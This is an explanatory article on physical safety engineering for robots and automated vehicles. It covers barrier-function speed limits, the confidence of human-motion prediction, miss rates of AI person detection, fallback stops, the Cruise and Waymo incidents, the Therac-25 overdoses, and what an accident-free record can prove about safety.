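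The safety controller applies the rule many times a second. If the proposed velocity breaks it, the controller substitutes the nearest velocity that doesn't:

minimise |u − u_proposed|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u is the velocity the robot will use. If a robot 0.8 m from a nurse tries to move towards her at 1 m/s, the controller cuts the speed to 0.3 m/s. It doesn't change a sideways movement, because that doesn't bring the robot closer to her.

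The constant α determines how late and how hard the robot brakes. A robot approaching at the highest permitted speed has to decelerate at α times that speed to stay within the rule. At 2 m, a constant of 1 per second requires gentle braking of 1.5 m/s². A constant of 3 per second would let the robot approach at 4.5 m/s from the same distance, but it would have to brake at 13.5 m/s², which is more than wheels on a warehouse floor can usually deliver.

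The mathematics guarantees safety only if the robot can follow the rule. The closing speed includes the person's own movement, so if the nurse walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot must already be backing away at 0.1 m/s when she is 2 m away, and at 1.3 m/s when she is 0.8 m away. It can't do this if there is a wall behind it. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a safety filter can run out of permitted actions or intervene abruptly if the planning software keeps proposing unsafe movements. They recommend that designers build safety into the planning too.

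### Allowing for unpredictable people

A robot can avoid many of these emergencies if it predicts where people are going, but its predictions may be wrong. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, showed how a robot can widen its margins when that happens. They start from a common model in which people usually, but not always, take the most direct route to their goal:

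P(u) ∝ e^(βQ(u))

P(u) is the probability that the person takes step u, and Q(u) is a score for how well that step serves her goal. A high β puts almost all the probability on the best step, while a β of zero makes every step equally likely. Fisac and colleagues use β to measure how well the robot's model explains her actions, and they update it as she moves. Other researchers had used it to measure how rational the person is.

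Imagine a woman walking towards a door, with spilled coffee in her way that the robot hasn't detected. In a simplified version with five possible directions, a high β gives a 90% chance that she walks straight on and 2.5% for each of the other four. A β of zero gives 20% for each direction. The robot starts out 80% confident in the high value, and then she steps to the left:

(0.8 × 0.025) / (0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.33

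After she steps left a second time, the robot's confidence in the high value falls to 6%. The robot now gives her a 24% chance of walking straight on, down from 76%, so it has to leave room for her on every side. Older observations gradually count for less, so it can leave less room again once she heads for the door.

Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β and demonstrated the method with a small quadcopter flying around a walking person. They added a margin for how far the quadcopter might stray from its path, and accepted a plan only if the predicted chance of a collision was at most 1%. That is a loose limit for safety engineering. If each plan carried a 1% risk, independent of the others, the chance of at least one collision in 100 plans would be 63%. The true figure should be much lower because the robot keeps replanning as the person moves, but a planner like this still needs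 a backup safety controller.

Later work has made the predictions faster. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) simulate many possible paths at once on a graphics processor. Their method updates its predictions 125 times a second, so a brisk walker moves about 1.3 cm between updates. The researchers tried it on a real robot among several people, whereas earlier demonstrations involved slow robots and at most two people. However, one of the planners they describe penalises a position only if the predicted chance of a collision there is at least 10%. The method also needs a list of places people might be heading for, such as the shelves in a grocery store.

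### Acting on a cautious estimate

Pagliarani and colleagues propose a more general rule for the robots of 2026. A robot may take action a only if L_α(a) > 0, where L_α(a) is a cautious lower estimate of the safety margin. Otherwise, it uses a fallback. The lowest margin during the action should fall below L_α(a) at most a fraction α of the time, where α is a small probability unrelated to the constant in the barrier function.

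In the earlier force example, the robot predicted a force of 60 newtons against a limit of 100, a margin of 0.4, and was wrong because the person leaned in. Suppose it was handing over a cup quickly but could have done it slowly. Allowing for people who lean in, its software estimates that the force would exceed 115 newtons in 5% of quick handovers and 80 newtons in 5% of slow ones. This gives a cautious margin of −0.15 for the quick handover and 0.2 for the slow one, so the robot has to choose the slow one. A robot that used only its best prediction would have judged both safe.

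Engineers can check the cautious estimate against trials. With α at 5%, the true margin should fall below the estimate in no more than 10 of 200 trials. Pagliarani and colleagues want those trials to include sensor noise, blocked views and conditions absent from the training data. If everyone in the trials stands still, for example, the estimate won't be cautious enough for people who lean in. They also want testers to check that the robot stops being overcautious once the uncertainty has passed.

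### How a check can miss the danger

Two layers of protection are much better than one only if they fail independently. Suppose the main software proposes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours and the safety controller misses one in 1,000 of these. A dangerous movement then gets through once in a million hours. But suppose both rely on the same camera, and a dirty lens causes a tenth of the dangerous proposals. The controller may miss all of those, and a dangerous movement would then get through about every 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

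A safety controller can also allow unsafe motion when its rule is correct but its sensor data is wrong. If a camera places the nurse 0.8 m away when she is 0.6 m away, the barrier function in the earlier example permits 0.3 m/s instead of 0.1 m/s. If the camera doesn't detect her, the function imposes no speed limit.

Neural networks that detect people can miss many of them in difficult conditions. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues developed a system to stop a robot arm when someone came near. On a deliberately hard set of 2,520 images, the system missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%. Some of those people were partly hidden behind boxes they were carrying. Others were in unusual positions, such as bending down to tie a shoe, or wore clothing that covered them completely. The rate would probably be lower on an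 ordinary day in a factory, although some of these situations also occur there.

The researchers suggest combining nine consecutive images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in all nine would be 0.2518⁹, or about 4 in a million, which they compare with the limit for performance level b. They acknowledge that the calculation fails if the misses have a common cause. This is a serious problem because a person who is hard to see while tying a shoe will be just as hard to see a fraction of a second later.

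The comparison also mixes units, because the performance level limits failures per hour, not per group of images. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 12,000 groups of nine in an hour. Even if misses were independent, a camera with someone constantly in view would miss them in all nine images of a group about once every 20 hours, whereas level b requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. Kurzidem and colleagues present the result as one step in a longer process, and they have added three ceiling cameras with different views and a conventional motion detector that doesn't need to recognise a person. But the motion detector may not detect someone who is keeping still.

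Waiting for more images also takes time. Nine images at that rate take 0.3 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost half a metre. With humanoids, there may be very little warning before an accident. Wen (2026) collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoids in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, and the most common was a robot falling onto someone. In about 73% of the accidents, two or more warning signs, such as a slipping foot and a twisting torso, overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. A check that needs a full second to respond would be too late for many of these accidents. Half the events came from online videos, so the percentages may not represent humanoids at work.

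### The dispute over Digit 5

On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a 129-kilogram humanoid that the company says can work close to people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier Digits had to stay behind barriers, and that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

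Most details of the design are company claims. Agility Robotics says that Digit 5 uses its own AI algorithms and several types of sensor to detect people, and that it then moves around them, stops or sits down. An independent safety controller oversees these responses and triggers them when someone is too close. Customers can't test this yet, and Agility expects to offer early access in the first half of 2027.

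The safety controller may be independent of the software that moves the robot, but it still depends on detecting people. If the AI misses a kneeling mechanic, the controller may not stop the robot even when it is working correctly. Agility has therefore put a learned model inside the safety function. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes this from using a conventional safety function to guard a machine that AI controls.

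People disagree about whether existing standards can cover such a model. In their bachelor's thesis, *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) argue that ISO 13849 assumes identical inputs will produce identical outputs, which may not be true of learned systems. OMRON, a maker of industrial automation equipment, likewise argues that neural networks can't count as deterministic for safety purposes, partly because faults in their hidden layers are hard to find, though neither source is about Digit.

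A trained network that is no longer learning will normally produce the same output for exactly the same image. But a camera almost never takes exactly the same image twice, and engineers can't list in advance which small differences will make the network fail to detect a person. They can measure how often this happens in the conditions they test, but this is weaker evidence than they can get for a simple rule about speed and distance.

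Agility accepts that its AI will sometimes fail. It proposes that makers measure how well such models perform, including how well they detect their own failures, and keep monitoring them after deployment. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer that runs Digit 5's person detection, offers a safety processor with its own power supply and clock. NVIDIA's software for fixed cameras also flags images unlike those in the training data, for example because the lights have dimmed, and signals the robot to fall back on its onboard safety functions. This check seems more likely to flag an image of a dark warehouse than an otherwise normal image that includes a kneeling mechanic.

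The same NVIDIA system can also weaken a layer of protection. In one example, an autonomous forklift keeps stopping because its sensors mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles. When the fixed cameras detect no workers in the loading area, the system temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions. NVIDIA claims that this makes the work faster and more reliably safe. But while those functions are muted, they can't protect anyone the cameras miss.

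Agility is also adding safeguards outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics to provide sensing that extends beyond Digit's own and a handheld device for stopping a robot. The device doesn't rely on the AI to detect anyone, but a person has to notice the danger.

The danger of a missed detection depends on what the AI is allowed to decide. If a conventional scanner stops the robot for any object within a metre, and the AI can only make the robot more cautious beyond that, a person the AI misses is no worse off than if there were no AI. But if the robot keeps moving at full speed because the AI has found nobody, every miss is dangerous. Agility's public descriptions don't make clear which applies to Digit 5. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*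 reports that Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, would describe the sensors only as several vision-based types and said the company was still building its safety case. Agility could answer many of the doubts by publishing how often the robot fails to detect people who are kneeling, partly hidden or unusually dressed.

### Recognising a dangerous instruction

A check on distance or speed can't detect a dangerous instruction. If someone tells a cleaning robot to mix bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, it can obey slowly, with nobody nearby, and still fill the room with toxic gas. The robot can refuse only if it has something like common sense about what causes injuries.

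*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes ASIMOV, a benchmark that Google DeepMind researchers created to test how often AI models agree with people about what a robot should do in hazardous situations. The researchers generated the situations from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes. They also gave the models written rules of conduct, called constitutions. The best combination of model and constitution agreed with people 84.3% of the time, and its constitution had been generated automatically from the same kinds of data.

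Google DeepMind released an expanded version in September 2025, with videos and new types of question. It reported that its own Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 performed best and that reasoning before answering helped. Because the company wrote the test and built the winning model, independent results would be more convincing.

An agreement rate of 84.3% means that the model disagreed with people in about one case in six. The rate doesn't separate dangerous actions that the model accepted from harmless ones that it rejected. A model may also recognise a hazard when someone asks about it but overlook the same hazard during a task.

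A fixed list of permitted objects is more dependable than a learned judge for hazards that designers can foresee, provided the robot can reliably identify objects such as a bottle of bleach. A learned judge is more useful for requests that designers didn't anticipate, where even an unreliable warning is better than none.

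## What should a robot do when it can no longer act safely?

A robot that can no longer act safely should usually stop, but stopping can hurt someone if the robot is balancing on two legs, holding a person up or blocking an ambulance. Designers therefore have to choose in advance what the robot will do in each situation if it can't safely carry on. This *fallback* can still fail if the robot's software misjudges the situation, or if the fallback depends on people who can't respond in time.

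### Kinds of fallback

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under power and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brakes the machine and then holds it still with the power on. A robot can also slow down, back away or hand control to a person.

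| Fallback | Suits | Can injure someone if |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power at once | An arm whose control software may be faulty | The robot falls or drops its load |
| Brake, then cut power | A fast, heavy arm that still responds to commands | The fault affects the braking |
| Hold still under power | A robot waiting for someone to walk past | The arm is pressing on someone, or a fault restarts it |
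| Slow down | A robot that may have detected a person | The person is closer than the robot estimates |
| Retreat | An arm that has trapped a hand | Somebody is standing behind it |
| Hand over to a person | A car that can't interpret a junction | The person is distracted, busy or out of contact |

A person triggers an *emergency stop*, usually by hitting a red button. The stop must be category 0 or 1, so the motors end up without power, and the robot must stay still until someone resets the button and gives a separate command to start. A scanner or safety controller triggers a *protective stop* automatically when someone comes too close, and in some applications the robot resumes by itself once the person has left. An emergency stop can deal with dangers that no sensor detects, but somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button.

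Either kind of stop can prolong an injury. If an arm pins a worker's hand to a table and then locks its joints, the hand stays pinned. The arm must back off a little, or a colleague must be able to push it aside with the power off.

### The minimal-risk condition

When an automated vehicle can no longer continue its trip, its software tries to reach a *minimal-risk condition*, such as being parked at the side of the road. The term comes from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automation. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the condition is only a "stable stopped" one that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible.

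Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, graded its cars' faults from 1 to 5. A car with a grade 2 fault could finish its trip under stricter limits, one with a grade 3 fault pulled over, and one with a grade 5 fault stopped in its lane. The grades described how well the car could still drive, not who was nearby. After a collision, the car used a separate procedure to choose between an emergency stop and pulling over, based partly on which part of the car was hit.

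### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the road ahead against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

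Cruise (2024) published two reports that it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with regulators and one by the engineering firm Exponent on the technical causes. They give this sequence:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead |
| −0.25 | The software starts to brake and steer |
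| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph; the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | The software detects a fault in the wheels' rotation and begins to stop |
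| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

The software recorded a side impact because the car's body hid most of the woman from its laser scanners. Just before the impact, the scanners could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it started a manoeuvre to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the spot as a suitable place to stop.

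Better recognition of pedestrians would not have prevented the dragging. Exponent found that the software treated anything it hit, other than a vehicle or large object, as a possible person, yet it still moved the car a twentieth of a second after stopping. The car finally stopped because the pedestrian's body had caused a fault in its wheels, not because any sensor had found her. Without that fault, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

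Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for its remote staff. They connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing bumps. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that anyone at Cruise did.

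The reports leave some doubt about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent said that a collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. But Koopman cites a calculation in the same report that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. At 18.4 mph, a car braking at 0.8 g needs about 14 feet to stop, which would have left the software and brakes about a quarter of a second to respond. The car had also sped up by about 8 mph while she was walking through its lane, because the software correctly predicted that she would be clear in time. The extra speed made it harder to stop if something unexpected happened.

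By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise staff played or tried to play a video without mentioning the dragging, which poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 cars. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favorably as possible. That makes their account of the second movement more credible, because it reflects badly on Cruise.

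### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The Cruise car would have done less harm by staying where it was. But a two-legged robot can't stay upright without power, because its motors have to keep correcting its balance. If a worker presses the emergency stop as a humanoid walks towards him, a category 0 stop, which cuts power to the motors immediately, could make the robot fall on him.

Agility's 129 kg Digit 5 stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU. A stiff pole of that height, released at a five-degree lean, takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor, and its top lands at about 7 m/s. A robot would fall differently because its legs would fold, but anyone within about two metres would still be in danger. A safety distance based only on the robot's braking distance would not account for a fall.

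Sitting down is a sensible fallback for Digit 5 because it lowers the robot's centre of mass and widens its base, so cutting the power should then be much less dangerous. If the centre of mass drops from 0.9 m to 0.4 m, the energy available for a fall shrinks by more than half. But sitting requires working legs, clear floor behind the robot and enough time. The humanoid accidents that Wen collected often gave very little warning, so a robot that has already slipped may not have time to sit. A robot also cannot sit under control if its battery fails.

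No published ISO standard covers this hazard in factories. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A second part will cover their installation.

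The project began in May 2025 and has more than 120 experts from 17 countries. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said in February 2026 that the project aimed to publish the standard in about May 2028. By June 2026 the text was a committee draft, which the experts could still change. Agility expects to put Digit 5 on general sale by the end of 2027, so the robot's first customers may have to judge its fallbacks without the standard. Agility is also helping to write the standard, which adds practical experience but gives the company a say in the rules for its own product.

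The standard won't cover humanoids in homes or in places open to the public. For example, it wouldn't cover the humanoid that hit a child at the dance in China.

### Robots that hold a person up

Cutting the power is also dangerous when a robot is carrying someone. If a care robot's motors lose power while it is holding a resident 0.8 m above the floor in a sling, she will hit the floor at about 4 m/s unless something else supports the sling. Designers can prevent this with spring-loaded brakes that clamp shut whenever the power fails, so that an emergency stop locks the hoist instead of releasing it.

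Locking the hoist leaves her hanging, though, and she may be in pain or unable to breathe easily, so a carer needs a crank or a release valve to lower her slowly by hand. The right fallback also changes during the lift. Before the sling takes her weight, the robot can stop. Above the bed it should lower her, and between the bed and the wheelchair it should hold her until a carer arrives.

A robot that steadies someone as she walks can't shut down just because she is close. In *Asimov's Laws won't stop robots harming humans*, Salge (2017) gives the example of a care robot that may have to catch an old person who falls. He proposes programming robots to preserve people's *empowerment*, or their ability to affect their surroundings. Since a serious injury reduces that ability, the robot would have a reason to catch a falling person, or even to push someone out of the way of a falling object.

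Salge and his colleagues tried this in simulations, where robots often behaved in surprisingly natural ways. Unlike a spring-loaded brake, though, this fallback requires the robot to predict what each possible action would do to the person. That is a weakness because a fallback is most necessary when the robot's predictions may be wrong.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Asking a person for help works as a fallback only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's filing with the state regulator, the cars then wait for an answer.

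Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic signals that day, but that a sudden rise in requests created a backlog and added to congestion. The company said it then paused the service and had its cars pull over so they would not obstruct emergency vehicles.

City officials described more serious consequences at a hearing in March 2026. At least three cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency workers. Waymo had mentioned none of this in its December account. In January, a company representative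 acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed emergency vehicles (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)).

Some reports overstate the number of cars involved. SFCTA and KQED refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo reported in its filing that only 829 operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Company data in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) explain the difference by showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, or about two per car. Nobody outside the company can check how long the cars blocked traffic, because Waymo declined to tell the city.

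Waymo's explanation for the backlog is plausible. In March it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Suppose cars normally send ten requests a minute, the staff can answer 20, and a blackout raises the requests to 30. The queue then grows by ten a minute. After half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the latest one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Doubling the staff would prevent the queue, but on an ordinary day three-quarters of its capacity would go unused.

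More staff would not help if the cars lost contact with them. The blackout also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), though Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the stoppage an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such emergencies (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff handling each car separately might have struggled to clear the street.

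Waymo has since updated its cars to cross dark junctions more decisively, trained more hotline staff and introduced a system for ranking urgent problems. Since 1 July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to connect emergency workers to a human within 30 seconds. On 4 July, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, and others stalled in traffic lanes (KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026)). The update for dark traffic lights would have done little to help with crowds, and answering the phone quickly doesn't guarantee that a remote operator can move the car.

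Designers can set different rules for the situations in which the Cruise and Waymo cars failed, since the Cruise car moved too soon and the Waymo cars waited too long. After any collision, a car should stay still until a person has checked around and under it. At a dark junction where it has hit nothing, a car that gets no answer within a minute or so could look for a place to pull over on its own. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that in the months before August 2023, San Francisco officials had documented dozens of cases of automated cars stopping unexpectedly and holding up traffic. Koopman suspects that criticism of these stops encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly.

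### The cost of a needless stop

Waymo's cars stopped partly out of caution, which left an ambulance patient worse off. Needless stops can also cause collisions. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) brakes at 7 m/s² for a plastic bag. The driver 20 metres behind brakes just as hard but takes 1.5 seconds to react, which is within the normal range for an obvious hazard. His car hits the robotaxi at a relative speed of about 10 m/s. Uber added the one-second braking delay described earlier because it feared such stops.

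Designers can compare the costs to decide how likely a danger must be before the robot stops. If p is the chance that the danger is real, carrying on has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of a missed danger. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × S, where S is the cost of a needless stop. This assumes that stopping prevents the harm completely. The robot should stop when carrying on costs more, which happens when:

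p > S / (S + M)

A hospital delivery robot's scanner may have detected someone behind a trolley. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the robot should stop whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. For a car in fast traffic, where braking could cause a crash, hitting a person might be only 20 times as bad as stopping needlessly, which raises the threshold to 1/21, or about 4.8%. At a 2% chance, the hospital robot should stop, while the car would do better to slow down gently and gather more information.

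At a threshold of 0.1%, as many as 999 of every 1,000 stops could be needless, and a frustrated porter might tape over the scanner. Suppose one needless stop in 1,000 leads to this, and the resulting harm averages 5,000. This adds an average of 5 to the harm from each needless stop, which raises the threshold to 6/1,006, or about 0.6%. The robot will stop less often, but its scanner is more likely to stay in use.

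These thresholds are only as reliable as the robot's estimate of p. If the software puts the chance of a person behind the trolley at 0.05% when it is really 1%, the robot drives on under either threshold, even though the expected loss is 10 from driving on and about 1 from stopping. A bumper that stops the motors doesn't depend on that estimate, but it acts only after the robot has touched someone.

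## How can makers avoid overrating the safety of their own robots?

Makers can avoid overrating their robots by looking hard for ways the robots could hurt someone, letting outsiders check the results, and restricting use until the evidence is strong enough. A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even a fairly dangerous machine can run for years before it seriously injures anyone. The usual teaching example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose maker trusted its software too much.

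### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, began selling the Therac-25 in late 1982. The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. Producing X-rays required a beam about 100 times as strong, which had to pass through a metal target and a filter on a rotating turntable before it reached the patient. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the strong beam came on, the beam reached the patient at full strength.

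Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25 machines, and six patients received massive overdoses from them between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) recounts the accidents using lawsuits and government files. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated them, so parts of the company's reasoning remain unknown.

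An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when the settings were wrong. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and instead relied on software for much of this protection. One programmer had written that software over several years. The Therac-20 had one of the same software errors. At the University of Chicago, students who typed in unusual ways kept blowing the machine's fuses, but the error never injured a patient. The two machines differed in other ways, but the comparison is strong evidence that the missing hardware mattered more than the programming mistake.

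Robot engineers draw on the case because a robot's software also controls physical energy near people. A maker who replaces a mechanical stop on a robot arm with a software limit is making the same substitution as AECL. Leveson and Turner argue that the lessons apply wherever computers control dangerous devices.

### The reports AECL dismissed

AECL's 1983 analysis of the machine's safety left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason. When hospitals began to report injuries, the company was slow to doubt the machine.

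| Overdose | What happened | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | A patient told the technician "You burned me"; the hospital's physicist later asked whether the beam could come on without being spread out | Said this was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | The display showed "no dose", so the operator kept pressing the key to proceed | Blamed a switch, though it couldn't reproduce the fault |
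| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | A patient developed a striped burn on her hip | Wrote that no malfunction could have caused it |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | The machine burned a patient and displayed "Malfunction 54" | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| Tyler, April 1986 | The same message appeared and a second patient was burned | Reproduced the fault once the hospital's physicist had explained how |
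| Yakima, January 1987 | A second patient received an overdose | Announced more changes; regulators told hospitals in February to stop routine use |

Both Tyler patients died of their injuries. In each case the operator had typed "x" for X-ray by habit and quickly corrected it to "e" for electron. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The strong beam then overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose. In the March accident they showed 6 units delivered out of 202, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, practised with her until he could type fast enough to produce the error at will.

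AECL's customers also came to share its confidence. After the Hamilton accident, the company modified the turntable switches and claimed that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, although it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it only suspected what had caused the accident. Yakima's physicist later wrote that, because of this claimed improvement, the staff had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned. An operator testified that her instructors had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

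Some of this is clearer in hindsight, since a burn can have several causes. AECL also sent an engineer to Hamilton and recalled the machine for changes. But Hager said the company told him in March 1986 that it knew of no overexposures, although it certainly knew of the one in Hamilton. The final recall added a hardware shutdown that worked independently of the software, which would protect patients from errors nobody had found yet as well as the known ones.

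### The Figure AI lawsuit

A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, raises some of the same issues, but its claims are so far unproven and the company denies them. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued on 21 November 2025. He says Figure dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, then fired him days after he raised safety concerns (Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025)).

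The complaint alleges that impact tests on the Figure 02 robot produced far more force than needed to fracture an adult's skull, and that a robot hit a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. According to a summary by the law firm DDG, it also alleges that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses, and removed a safety feature for the sake of appearance. Futurism also reports claims that weekly safety meetings with the chief executive became quarterly, and that the chief engineer "gutted" a safety plan that investors had already seen.

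Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will disprove his allegations in court. No ruling or settlement appears to be public.

Both sides have money at stake. Gruendel is seeking damages, and investors had valued Figure at $39 billion two months before he sued, according to Ngo's *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could* (2025). His claim that the robot could fracture a skull got the most attention, but many factory robots are strong enough to do that, and the danger depends on who can get near them and what restrains them. The alleged lack of an incident log, if confirmed, would show more about how the company treats evidence, and a court can check it fairly easily. Before the dispute, Figure had announced a centre for humanoid safety and planned to publish quarterly reports on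 its work, according to heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot has worked for n hours without seriously injuring anyone. If injuries happen at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

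e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. At any higher rate, there would have been at least one injury more than 95% of the time.

Agility Robotics reports that its warehouse humanoid Digit 4 has worked for more than 65,000 hours. Its announcement gives no injury figures, but if there were no serious injuries, the upper bound on their rate would be 3 per 65,000 hours, or about one per 21,700 hours. A robot running 20 hours a day would reach 21,700 hours in about three years.

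Digit may be much safer than one serious injury per 21,700 hours, but Agility can't rule out that rate from the robot's record so far. To show that serious injuries happen less than once per million hours, Agility would need about 3 million hours without one, 46 times as many as it has. If one serious injury occurred along the way, it would need about 4.7 million hours in total. A fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day could complete 3 million hours in ten months, but if the true rate were one per 21,700 hours, the robots would seriously injure about 138 people in that time.

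The hours also have to resemble the intended use. Every current Digit works in a cage or a separate zone because it can't yet detect people, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*. If someone was within a robot's reach for 1% of the time, only 650 of the 65,000 hours are evidence about work near people, and the upper bound on the injury rate for those hours is one serious injury per 217 hours. Digit 5, which Agility wants to use without barriers, also has new legs, carries 40% more and relies on a new system for detecting people. Its predecessor's record is good evidence about worn joints and dropped boxes, but hardly any evidence about whether Digit 5 would hit a mechanic kneeling in its path.

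The Therac-25 had a clean record for two years in Tyler, where the cancer centre treated more than 500 patients with it. By the same formula, that record could not rule out a rate of one serious overdose per 167 patients. AECL's quality manager told customers that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if nothing dangerous had happened in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been one per 900 hours, which cannot support a figure like one in 100 billion.

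Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents* lists "confusing reliability with safety" as a separate cause of the accidents. A machine can work almost every time and still kill someone on a rare occasion when it fails. Agility reports that Digit 4 moved 100,000 plastic totes at a warehouse near Atlanta with about 98% accuracy. That figure measures reliability, and a customer shouldn't read it as a measure of safety.

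### Hazard analysis

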